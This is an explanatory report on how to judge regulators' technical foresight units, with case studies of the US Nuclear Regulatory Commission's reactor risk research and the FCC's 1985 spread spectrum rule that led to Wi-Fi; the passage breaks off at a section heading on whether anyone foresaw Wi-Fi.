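# Track record of regulators' in-house technical foresight units

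## What technical foresight units do and how to judge them

A technical foresight unit is a standing group of technical staff, inside or beside a regulator, whose job is to spot changes in technology or risk and explain them to decision makers before anyone needs to write a rule. The staff, who may be engineers, economists, biologists or computer scientists, read research, talk to companies, sometimes run their own tests, and give advice based on what they learn. Governments have set up such units in fields as different as nuclear safety and fertility treatment. The AI safety institutes are among the newest. They test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to make rules.

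Unlike foresight units, inspectors check whether companies obey existing rules. A nuclear inspector checks whether a plant meets the terms of its licence, while a foresight researcher at the same agency studies whether the licence still covers the ways the plant could fail. Outside advisory committees are more like foresight units because their members also look ahead, but those members usually keep their main jobs elsewhere, meet about once a month, and rely on officials to draft their reports. Foresight staff work on the problem full time, have access to the regulator's files, and know which colleagues they have to persuade. The drawback of working inside the regulator is that the agency they may need to contradict also sets their budget.

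### Why regulators want early warning

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival in use and a rule or decision that deals with it. Some lag is useful, since a rule written too soon may fit a version of the technology that nobody ends up using. But waiting also causes problems, and David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of them. Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, by the time governments moved against lead in petrol, carmakers had spent decades designing engines for leaded fuel.

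A foresight unit works on the knowledge side of Collingridge's dilemma by trying to understand a technology sooner, while it is still easy to steer. Collingridge had little trust in forecasting and advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. His doubt is a fair challenge to any unit, because staff who see no further than the trade press don't help a regulator understand a technology any sooner.

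### Horizon scanning in practice

The best-documented method is horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. *Scanning the horizon* (Hines, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about 100 publications on how people do it in health and biomedicine, and described a common sequence. Scanners collect signals from journals, patents, company news and conferences, discard the irrelevant ones, rank the rest, assess those at the top, and send the results to people who might use them. The review covered scans that looked two to fifteen years ahead, on the reasoning that anything nearer is already in late development and anything much further off is too uncertain to be useful.

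The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, runs this sequence in-house. *Horizon scanning at EMA* (Dias Correia, Cordo' and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff screen sources daily, choose topics once a year, and write long reports on them, with a horizon of three to ten years. In their report on Alzheimer's disease, staff pointed out that results in animals were failing to carry over to patients, and that no biological marker had qualified as a stand-in for clinical benefit. The agency then published a paper proposing to revise its guideline for Alzheimer's trials. This is an effect on a regulator's guidance, but Dias Correia and colleagues, most of whom work at the agency, chose the example.

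The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council is an advisory committee with a similar task. Its members have included an eye doctor, the founder of a laser company and a scholar of justice systems, with civil servants in support. The Council's *About us* page describes a scan, published in December 2020, for which it gathered and ranked 542 innovations likely to reach the market within ten years. Council minutes from August 2020 show that members considered where they could add most, how soon benefits would come, and whether the subject would resonate with others, "including the government of the day". They chose genetic technologies, fusion energy, drones and medical devices. Fusion fell within Collingridge's early window. It might take longer to arrive than the others, but members saw a chance to influence its regulation while the rules were still forming, and the pressing question was which regulator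 should be responsible for it.

The Regulatory Horizons Council became part of the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2025. Under its February 2026 charter, the government sets the Council's work programme each year, though members may propose extra subjects. In return, the government undertakes to publish a formal answer within three months of receiving advice, accepting or rejecting each recommendation and giving reasons where it disagrees. Few advisers get such clear terms. The charter also steers the Council towards promising products, since its purpose is to speed the safe introduction of innovations with high potential benefit, so its scans may miss dangers that aren't tied to any product.

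Regulators can also scan jointly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators of competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct. According to its *Horizon Scanning and Emerging Technology* page (2023), this joint work adds to the scanning that each member does alone. The DRCF published papers on quantum technologies and immersive environments in one year, and on digital identity and synthetic media in the next. The synthetic media paper looked three to five years ahead, at risks such as disinformation and at remedies such as watermarks. By April 2023, when the DRCF described this work, members of the public could already make convincing synthetic images with ordinary web tools. The paper was useful mostly as a shared explanation for several regulators, rather than as an early warning.

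Technology horizon scanning is common, but outsiders have little basis for telling good scans from bad. The OECD working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises carried out between 2020 and 2025 by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. As part of the groundwork, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI collected 64 openly available scans in *Scan of scans*. The OECD paper says that early signals are hard to interpret and calls for robust standards. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes that, in medicine at least, scanners still have no agreed way even to report how they found and selected their topics.

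### Four questions to ask of a unit

The obvious first test of a foresight unit is which developments its staff spotted. A development that went on to matter is a hit if they flagged it and a miss if they didn't, and a flagged development that came to nothing is a false alarm. Sorting a unit's record this way requires written, dated warnings that are specific enough to be proved wrong.

The next thing to ask is how early the warning came. Lead time is the gap between a unit's first documented warning and the event or market change it warned of. More is generally better, but precision tends to suffer. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, compared the licensing dates that drug companies had given to England's health scanning centre with the dates on which the licences actually came. Only 24% of the predictions, 26 of 108, fell within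 a month of the truth, and these were companies talking about their own products. Among the 45 predictions made more than two years ahead, nine were accurate and 30 were too optimistic. The authors concluded that information is less reliable beyond two years. Their own counts make the difference look modest, however: 17 of the 63 shorter-range predictions were accurate, or 27%, against 20% for the longer ones. (The paper's summary gives a figure of almost two thirds for the short-range predictions, but that is the share of accurate predictions that were short-range.)

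Units can also be judged on uptake, meaning whether decision makers changed a rule, a budget or an inspection because of the unit's advice. This is hard to establish because officials usually hear about a new technology from several sources, so a rule that follows a unit's warning may not have resulted from it. A published reply of the kind the UK government must now give its Council at least shows that someone read the advice. The strongest evidence is a document in which the decision maker cites the unit's work as a reason for the change.

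The last question is how the unit found and kept experts, and whether it outlasted a change of leadership. Regulators often compete for staff with the industries they regulate, and many rely on secondments, temporary postings of experts from universities, companies or other agencies. In August 2020 members of the Regulatory Horizons Council discussed finding partners who could lend people or even pay for work, and noted that they would have to manage the conflicts of interest. Scanning alone can be very cheap. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist, 2019), by the organisers of an annual scan of emerging conservation issues, puts their whole yearly budget at £9,000. That would not pay one full-time expert, so the participants' time presumably comes from their employers, whereas a regulator that wants experts on hand to explain a warning has to pay for them.

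These questions overlap with what practitioners look for. *Effective early warning systems for new and emerging health technologies* (2007) lists five primary characteristics of a good system: relevance, independence, resources, defined customers and a clear path to decision makers. Only relevance has much to do with how well a unit spots new technologies, since the other four concern its place in its institution.

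### How to score a scan

Detection is the one question that can be assessed with arithmetic. The method comes from medicine, where doctors score a diagnostic test by comparing its results with what later proves to be wrong with the patient. For example, a hypothetical unit considers 200 candidate technologies and flags 40. Years later, 20 of the 200 have turned out to matter, and the unit had flagged 15 of them.

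| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 hits | 25 false alarms | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 misses | 155 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of important technologies that the unit flagged: 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of unimportant ones that it correctly did not flag: 155 of 180, or about 86%. The share of flagged technologies that proved important, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is 15 of 40, or 37.5%. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. A unit could score 100% on sensitivity by flagging everything, or 100% on specificity by flagging nothing.

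The predictive value also depends on how rare important technologies are, which the staff cannot control. If only four of the 200 had mattered, the unit would have caught three and raised about 27 false alarms at the same sensitivity and specificity, so only one flag in ten would have been a hit even though the unit was just as skilled.

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) tested the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave the health service early warning of new treatments and devices. It compared the centre's predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that experts judged to have had a large impact (its sensitivity) and set aside 73% of the rest (its specificity). Only 14% of the flagged technologies had a large impact, but that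 was about seven times the 2% rate among those set aside. The false alarms may be worth accepting for a health service that can tolerate reading some unnecessary briefings.

The sample included few important technologies, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%, which is about what one would get from catching five important technologies out of seven. One more miss would have lowered the estimate to 57%. The researchers worked at the University of Birmingham, which ran the centre, and they called their expert benchmark imperfect. They judged the accuracy "acceptable", which is consistent with the data, but so is much lower accuracy.

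Conservation scientists have also scored their own horizon scanning. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 topics in the first global conservation horizon scan, of 2009, through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution, had had widespread salience and effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Counting the moderate group as hits gives 11 of 15, or 73%; leaving it out gives 5 of 15, or 33%. Neither figure measures sensitivity, because the review started from the list and so could not count topics the scanners had missed. The scores also partly reflected how much attention a topic had received. The top group included synthetic meat, which no government had yet approved for sale when the review appeared.

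A Spanish evaluation has the same limitation. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 health technologies that a national programme had flagged between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% of the flagged technologies later received a full official assessment, in each case three years after the flag. This is useful evidence on lead time but a weaker test of foresight, because a flag may itself have prompted the assessment.

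Scored records like these are scarce. One of the few examples from defence is later researchers' scoring of the US Army's technology forecasts. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017) gathered 896 predictions from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. The predictions about health technologies looked less than twelve years ahead on average, so the target dates for many had already passed, but nobody had yet checked their accuracy.

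### Where such judgements go wrong

Hindsight is the most familiar problem in judging these units. After a reactor fails or a bank collapses, the memo that mentioned the weakness looks prophetic, and people forget the fifty memos about other weaknesses. The fair test is what a reader could have concluded from all fifty-one memos on the day that memo arrived.

Vague forecasts are hard to score. A collection that Doos and colleagues assembled in 2017 includes the prediction "the further development of three-dimensional imaging techniques", which almost any progress would confirm. The organisers of the conservation scan reported in The Applied Ecologist that their most successful issues had been specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. They also favoured specific issues because people find it difficult to respond to a general worry.

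False alarms are more likely than hits to go unrecorded, sometimes because of how a study is designed. The 2016 comparison of drug licensing dates by Doos and colleagues included only drugs that had won a licence. It therefore left out any confident date a company had given for a drug that then failed its trials, so the true record was probably worse than 24%. A unit can also leave false alarms out of its annual report, for less innocent reasons. In October 2020 the Regulatory Horizons Council discussed how hard it would be to evaluate its own work robustly, and one stated purpose of the evaluation was to produce evidence for future funding decisions. Officials who need to show success to secure funding have little reason to look for their mistakes.

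A good warning may also prevent what it predicts. Simpson and colleagues raised this about their own results, because early warning systems exist largely to help control how a technology spreads, and a warning that works may reduce the impact that would have proved it right. If a regulator tightens a rule and no accident follows, the warning looks like a false alarm. Sometimes it helps to compare with another country that had the same technology and did not act. More often the best available evidence is the dated sequence of warning, decision and change, plus a plausible account of how the harm would have happened.

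The units that get studied may not be typical. Hines and colleagues suspected that their review had mostly found scanning by organisations that tend to publish. Historians have a similar bias towards units connected to a famous disaster or success. Case histories of such units can show how a warning travels through an agency, or fails to, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often foresight works. That would require a unit's complete output over a fixed period, including the memos that nobody followed up, and most agencies have never published such a record.

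## Nuclear safety: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk researchers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants. In 1975, its first year, it published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call by its document number, WASH-1400. The study set out to identify the ways a reactor core could melt and how likely each one was. Its warning could be checked against a real accident less than four years later, when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

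The study began under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), an NRC history that draws heavily on a lecture by the agency's historian and a former head of its research office, traces the study to an embarrassment over earlier accident estimates. In 1957 government scientists estimated the consequences of a worst-case reactor accident but could not say how likely one was. A 1965 update for larger reactors predicted much worse consequences, and the Atomic Energy Commission chose not to publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, officials refused and promised a new study that would include probabilities.

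Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in March 1972 a technical adviser at the commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the commission had recruited to lead the study. Rasmussen and Saul Levine, a commission official, directed more than 50 staff and contractors. The NRC puts the cost at $3 million over three years and acknowledges that some officials wanted the results to prove that reactors were safe.

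### Event trees and fault trees

Until then, designers had listed the accidents they judged credible and equipped each plant to survive them. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability of each accident, so it had to break each one into steps that engineers had some experience with.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. It splits wherever a safety system or an operator should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path ends in a safe shutdown, a damaged core or something in between. A fault tree works backwards from a single failure, such as a valve that won't close, to the faulty parts and human mistakes that could produce it. The probabilities of rare causes roughly add up if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, while those of independent causes multiply if all of them must happen together.

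The numbers in this example are invented. A relief valve can stick open because it jams (probability 0.006 each time it opens) or because its control circuit fails (0.004), so the fault tree gives a total of about 0.01. That figure goes into the event tree. Three times a year, a reactor loses its feedwater, the flow that carries heat away through the steam generators. Pressure rises and the relief valve opens. One time in a hundred, the valve sticks open and cooling water escapes through it. Emergency pumps replace the water, but one time in a hundred the operators misread their instruments and turn the pumps off.

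| Path after a loss of feedwater | Per reactor each year | Across 70 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes again | 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 | about 208 a year |
| Valve sticks, operators keep cooling running | 3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0297 | about 2 a year |
| Valve sticks, operators cut off cooling | 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0003 | 0.021 a year, or one in about 48 years |

The owner of one such reactor would expect the accident about once in 3,300 years and might reasonably focus on other risks, but a regulator overseeing 70 of them would expect it within a working lifetime or so. The regulator would also see about two near misses a year, roughly a hundred for every accident, and each would show most of the chain of events that leads to the accident.

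The arithmetic holds only if the steps are independent. If two backup pumps each fail one time in a hundred, both should fail together one time in 10,000. But if the same technician services both wrongly one time in a thousand, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the true probability is about ten times higher. A contractor who tried to estimate probabilities for the 1965 update put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 10<sup>8</sup> and one in 10<sup>16</sup> a year. According to Bartel, the lower estimate would mean waiting about 700,000 times the age of the universe for an accident, and officials came to blame the error on common-cause failures.

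### Small leaks and large claims

The rules at the time focused on a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances such as a loss of feedwater, and human error contributed more to the risk.

After a large leak, the pressure collapses, and automatic systems can flood the core using high-volume, low-pressure pumps. After a small leak, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs pumps that can work against it, though they deliver less water, and it depends more on operators who understand what is happening. The team also drew attention to station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating current and with it most of its pumps.

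The team estimated that serious accidents were more frequent than experts had assumed but that most would do less harm. Levine compared the 1975 rules with these results and found some too strict and others inadequate, and a regulator could have acted on both findings.

The public heard mainly that the risk was low. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. In its October 1975 press release for the final report, the NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The estimates for reactor accidents rested on thin data, unlike the exact odds of a poker hand, and the executive summary did little to make that difference clear.

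### The Lewis report

Criticism of the summary reached Congressman Morris Udall, who pressed the NRC for an independent review. In July 1977 the agency appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included reactor specialists, a utility-industry researcher and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who still doubted that the method could show that the risk of a meltdown was very low.

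Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data for many components, could not quantify common-cause failures, and in places had invented statistical methods that were wrong. The reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

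The study's critics and defenders disagreed about whether it had overestimated or underestimated the risk. Consultants at Science Applications, Inc., compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. They calculated that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, but that its average risk was most likely 12 times too high. Both sides therefore agreed that the estimates were less precise than the study had stated.

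Lewis and his colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and faster. The trees could show which accidents mattered most even when nobody could put a reliable number on any of them. The reviewers complained that the agency had made too little use of these findings. The study had identified routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important, but neither the NRC's researchers nor its rule-writers had given them matching priority. Among other things, the reviewers recommended closer coordination between the risk analysts and the licensing staff.

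The Commission responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979). The commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. They also supported wider use of the method and told staff to use its estimates to compare designs or requirements, though never as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The statement was a fair reading of the Lewis report, but the headlines were simpler. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study.

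### Three Mile Island as a test

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its normal feedwater, a routine disturbance. The backup pumps failed to take over because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. The relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained out through this small leak, the operators mistakenly shut off pumps that they needed, and the core began to melt.

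Rasmussen's team had therefore identified the right class of accident about three and a half years before it happened, counting from their final report. But their trees contained no path in which operators turned off essential pumps because they had misread a meter. The pressurised water reactor they had studied, at Surry in Virginia, was also a Westinghouse design, with different steam generators from the Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island. They correctly predicted that the containment building would hold most of the radioactive material after severe core damage.

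A more specific warning had come in September 1977 from another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal shut a feedwater valve while the reactor was running at low power. According to the NRC's later record of the event, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The gauge for the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, rose to its maximum, suggesting plenty of water while the plant was losing it. About 25 minutes passed before an operator realised what had happened and closed a second valve behind the stuck one.

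That is the second row of the event tree above. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The company did not act on the warning, and information about the event did not reach the right people inside the NRC either.

Rasmussen's results identified the kind of risk the agency should look for, and the Davis-Besse incident was an example of it. Acting on either might have helped prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, but responding to Davis-Besse would have taken much less work, since a page of instructions to the operators of a few similar plants might have been enough. To write that page, someone at the NRC had to connect the incident to Rasmussen's results. The Lewis report, published between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, had found that the agency's risk analysts and licensing staff were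 too disconnected for that.

### After the accident

Levine, who was the NRC's research director by 1976, had already tried to fill the gaps in the study. The accident gave him a reason that everyone accepted. Within months his office was working on earthquakes, fires and human reliability, all areas where Lewis and his colleagues had found the study weak.

The agency also began to analyse near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. Analysts take a real event, treat the failures that happened as certain, and calculate how likely the rest of the accident sequence was to follow. With the invented figures used earlier, a reactor has a 0.0003 chance of the accident in an ordinary year. Once the feedwater has failed and the valve has stuck, the accident requires only the operators' mistake, and the chance rises to 0.01. An analyst who did this calculation for Davis-Besse would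 have had a reason to contact the licensing staff. The research office now runs the programme and publishes its results, so outsiders can see which events the analysts considered dangerous. These results are closer to a scoreable record than what most foresight units produce.

Rules took longer. The NRC did not adopt its station blackout rule, which requires plants to cope for a set period without alternating current, until 1988, 13 years after Rasmussen's team had identified the danger. Risk analysis had begun as the regulator's way to identify dangers before the companies it regulated did, but within a few years the industry was using it too. In 1981 companies began a research programme on severe accidents to head off new rules, and by 1984 they had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had suggested.

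In December 1990 the research office published NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400. NUREG-1150 analysed five American plants with 15 more years of data. It found patterns similar to Rasmussen's but somewhat safer plants, which fits the consultants' view that the old average was too high. The NRC had also learned from the Lewis report's complaint about peer review. At the Commission's request, the research office set up an outside committee in June 1989 to examine the draft before anyone relied on it.

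By 1995 the Commission had endorsed risk analysis for all regulatory matters where the data could support it, and in 1998 it issued a guide that let plant owners use such analysis to justify changes to their licence conditions. Risk analysis, which Lewis had wanted the agency to adopt faster, took two decades to become ordinary practice. It still supplements the older rules, and the Commission has never acted on a 2012 staff proposal to rebuild its regulations around risk.

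### What the researchers foresaw of Fukushima

In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan. Emergency power kept the cooling running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant until the tsunami knocked out that power, and three cores melted. The three reactors were of the same boiling water family as those at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the other plant that Rasmussen's team had analysed. More than 35 years earlier, the team had therefore already published how a total loss of power could lead to a melted core.

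The NRC's research had anticipated the sequence of events at Fukushima but not the tsunami that caused it. WASH-1400 covered accidents that start inside a plant at full power. Bartel credits NUREG-1150 with analysing events like Fukushima, which is true of the sequence but overstates how far the report dealt with the tsunami, since it studied five plants on American sites. The tsunami was also the kind of common cause that Lewis and his colleagues had worried about, because separate backup systems protect against independent failures but one flood can disable them all. The American blackout rule required plants to prepare for hours without power, and Fukushima's reactors went without it for days.

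The NRC did not regulate Japan's plants, so none of this was a failure to warn Japan. But it suggests that an analyst can describe the middle of an accident well and still be wrong about how it will start. In the same year, flooding on the Missouri River threatened the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still lists risk-informed decision-making, including the handling of natural hazards, among the areas where the NRC must improve. GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it received a year earlier.

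### The research office and its people

The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research is responsible for most of this work. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that section 205 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 established the office and that the Commission cannot abolish it without new legislation. Few foresight units have that protection. But the Act leaves the Commission wide discretion over what the office studies, so a chairman can still shrink it.

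The right expertise was hard to find from the start. When General Electric first tried to calculate accident probabilities in the 1950s, its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. Rasmussen, a professor from outside the agency, brought both kinds of people together for his study. Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, joined the research office as deputy director in August 1978, on leave from the University of California, and later led it. He was already working there when he signed a report criticising the office's priorities.

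The office sent most of its laboratory work elsewhere. After 1979 its earthquake research went to Lawrence Livermore and its studies of fire and human error went to Sandia, both government-owned national laboratories now under the Department of Energy. Such laboratories give a regulator access to specialists it could not keep busy full time, because other customers pay for them between its projects. The regulator still needs enough experts of its own to choose the questions and judge the answers. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, and Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it combined promotion with regulation. A regulator's research becomes less independent as it relies more on work that the department plans and pays for.

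The office's reliance on the Energy Department's laboratories is likely to grow. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to reorganise for faster licensing. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2026), a notice on the new structure, sets out plans for a "right-sized" research programme that uses the Energy Department's work at the laboratories. The office also takes over the agency's technical training, so it may gain staff while it loses researchers.

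The NRC's budget request for fiscal 2027 would fund the equivalent of 134 full-time research staff for operating and new reactors combined, down 28% from 185 in the 2025 budget. Staffing for reactor safety as a whole would fall by 12%. The research figures are budget lines, not the research office's total headcount. For new reactors, the agency says that the Commission wants a narrower research scope and that resources must move from "readiness activities" to licensing. Readiness means studying designs before anyone applies to build them, which is the foresight part of the researchers' job.

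Experienced staff have been leaving as well. The NRC had 2,885 employees in January 2025. *August Senate EPW Request*, its written answers to senators that summer, reported that 112 had accepted the government's offer of deferred resignation. Ten of them were from the research office, including senior specialists in reactor systems, electrical engineering and the behaviour of soil and rock. The office had hired three people, including an administrative assistant. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told senators the agency lost 510 people and added 59 in the 16 months to May 2026.

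GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 audit, attributes most of the net loss of staff in the two years ending June 2026 to voluntary retirements. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more. By July 2026 the agency had used them only to pay 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses. Managers said they were waiting for a workforce planning tool, which was late.

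### Answers to the four questions

The researchers found that small leaks and blackouts deserved more attention than large pipe breaks, and events proved them right on both. Their low ranking of fire looks like a miss. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 600 cables important to safety, and the research office has worked on fire risk ever since. False alarms are almost impossible to count, because decades without an accident can be consistent with a forecast of one accident in thousands of reactor-years.

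The warnings came early enough to act on. The Lewis panel's gave the least notice, coming six months before the Three Mile Island accident, and even that left time to write to plant operators. When the agency did act, it usually did so after an accident. In January 1979 the commissioners accepted the method and asked staff for detailed procedures by the end of June, which was a reasonable timetable, but the accident happened first. The clearest case of the agency acting without a meltdown to force it is the outside review of NUREG-1150, which changed how the agency does research but not what plants must do.

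The NRC borrowed experts from universities and from laboratories that would exist without it, and it kept a core group of its own under a law that has stayed in force through every change of chairman. That group is now shrinking. The agency expects more applications for unfamiliar reactor designs, for which there is little operating experience to use in a fault tree, but it has chosen to study them less in advance.

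## Telecommunications: engineers and economists at the US Federal Communications Commission

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may transmit on which radio frequencies in the United States, except those the federal government uses. It is run by five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Communications Commission*, 2025). They need engineers to tell them whether one transmitter will drown out another, and economists to tell them how to share out frequencies that several companies want. Two small offices have supplied most of that advice, and each office's best-known work dates from May 1985. The FCC's staff mostly looked for useful things that the rules prevented, unlike the nuclear researchers, who had looked for dangers that the rules ignored.

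### A military technique looking for civilian users

In the summer of 1979 Michael Marcus, an engineer who worked on protecting military radios from jamming at a Pentagon think tank, met Stephen Lukasik at an Army meeting. Lukasik had directed ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was now the FCC's chief scientist. He asked Marcus which new technologies the Commission's rules were holding back. Marcus named spread spectrum, adaptive antennas and millimetre waves (radio frequencies above 30 GHz), and within four months he had joined the FCC. The fullest account of what followed is Marcus's own, *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*, on the website of Marcus Spectrum Solutions, the consultancy he later founded.

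Lukasik was asking because President Carter had ordered agencies in March 1978 to review their old regulations, including whether technology had made them outdated. The order did not strictly bind the FCC, an independent agency, but its chairman, Charles Ferris, chose to follow it. The radio rules then listed what users could do and in effect banned everything else. For example, mobile radio users could send AM and FM signals, but it took the Commission a long series of separate decisions to let all of them send digital ones.

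A conventional radio transmits in as narrow a channel as it can. A spread spectrum radio spreads the same power over a much wider band, using a code shared with the receiver. In frequency hopping, the transmitter jumps from channel to channel in a coded order. In direct sequence, it combines the data with a much faster stream of coded bits. The receiver uses the code to recombine the signal, which also spreads out any interference received with it.

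The FCC paid the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, $55,652 to study whether civilians could use spread spectrum, with Marcus as project officer. Scales (1980), in *Potential Use of Spread Spectrum Techniques in Non-Government Applications*, used an example to show why other radio users might tolerate it. If a transmitter spreads its signal evenly over 1,000 kHz, an ordinary receiver that listens to a slice 14 kHz wide picks up only 1.4% of the power.

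That reduction is not always enough, because the weak remaining signal from a nearby transmitter can still swamp a distant one. Scales reviewed studies of spread spectrum in the bands that taxis and police used, and most of the detailed ones were discouraging. In one, a single transmitter degraded reception at a base station 15 to 20 km away. Proving that a system was harmless could also take a lot of work. When the Pentagon wanted to share an aviation band with its own spread spectrum system, it needed about 1,500 hours of bench tests, 1,000 hours of flight tests and eight person-years of analysis.

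Scales suggested a way round this. Regulators had set aside several bands for industrial, scientific and medical equipment that uses radio waves for purposes other than communication, such as microwave ovens. With one exception, other users of these bands had no protection from interference, so new users could hardly leave them worse off. Scales thought it "impossible to predict" which new civilian uses people would propose, "if any". He also noted that a satellite beaming solar power to earth, then under discussion, could make the band around 2.45 GHz unusable over wide areas. Nobody built the satellite, and the first mass-market Wi-Fi equipment used that band.

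### The 1985 rule

The FCC opened its inquiry on 30 June 1981 with a proposal to let spread spectrum share frequencies with existing services. Users of those frequencies objected that they would suffer interference they could not trace. Marcus's team narrowed the plan, and in May 1984 proposed unlicensed use in three of the industrial bands, partly because a proposal for any other band would draw objections. The Commission adopted the rule, *Amendment of the rules to authorize spread spectrum and other wideband emissions* (1985), on 9 May 1985. Anyone could now sell equipment for the bands at 902–928, 2,400–2,483.5 and 5,725–5,850 MHz if it spread its signal and transmitted at no more than one watt. Unlicensed devices had existed since the 1930s, but only at low power and for purposes the FCC had approved one at a time.

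Accounts of the opposition differ. In slides for IEEE 802, the committee that writes the main standards for local networks, Marcus recalled that Hewlett-Packard supported the plan and most of the industry opposed it. Cordless phone makers feared that it would delay their own request for frequencies. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023), the few supporters included Lucasfilm, the company behind Star Wars, which had had trouble transmitting the voice of the robot C-3PO. But Lemstra and Hayes (2008), in *Unlicensed Innovation*, write that many commenters on the 1984 proposal favoured it. Both accounts may be right, since the narrower plan threatened fewer people and large companies have more influence than the number of letters they send would suggest.

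Mark Fowler, who had succeeded Ferris under President Reagan, said in 2008 that Marcus had convinced him in a meeting to put the rule to a vote. Few foresight units have a chairman's statement that their advice caused a decision, though Fowler made his 23 years after the decision.

### From cash registers to Wi-Fi

NCR made cash registers, and its customers paid for rewiring every time they rearranged a shop floor. In 1987 its engineers in Utrecht began work on a wireless link, and they chose the FCC's new bands for it. Lemstra and Hayes (Hayes worked for NCR) date the first real civilian products to 1988. In 1990 the standards body IEEE set up a working group on wireless networks, chaired by Hayes. The first Wi-Fi standard appeared in 1997, and according to EE World, Apple began selling laptops with built-in Wi-Fi in 1999.

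The FCC itself nearly obstructed Wi-Fi. Some early manufacturers had saved money by barely spreading their signals. After competitors complained, the Commission amended its rule in 1990 to require direct sequence equipment to show that its coding gave a tenfold advantage over interference. NCR's engineers had chosen an 11-bit code, which narrowly passed. The version of Wi-Fi that reached the mass market sent data up to 11 times faster in the same width of channel, and people inside and outside the FCC doubted whether it still complied. The Commission decided not to pursue the question. Marcus had opposed the amendment because he thought customers would reject poor products without help, but by then he had no influence over it.

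### Whether anyone saw Wi-Fi coming

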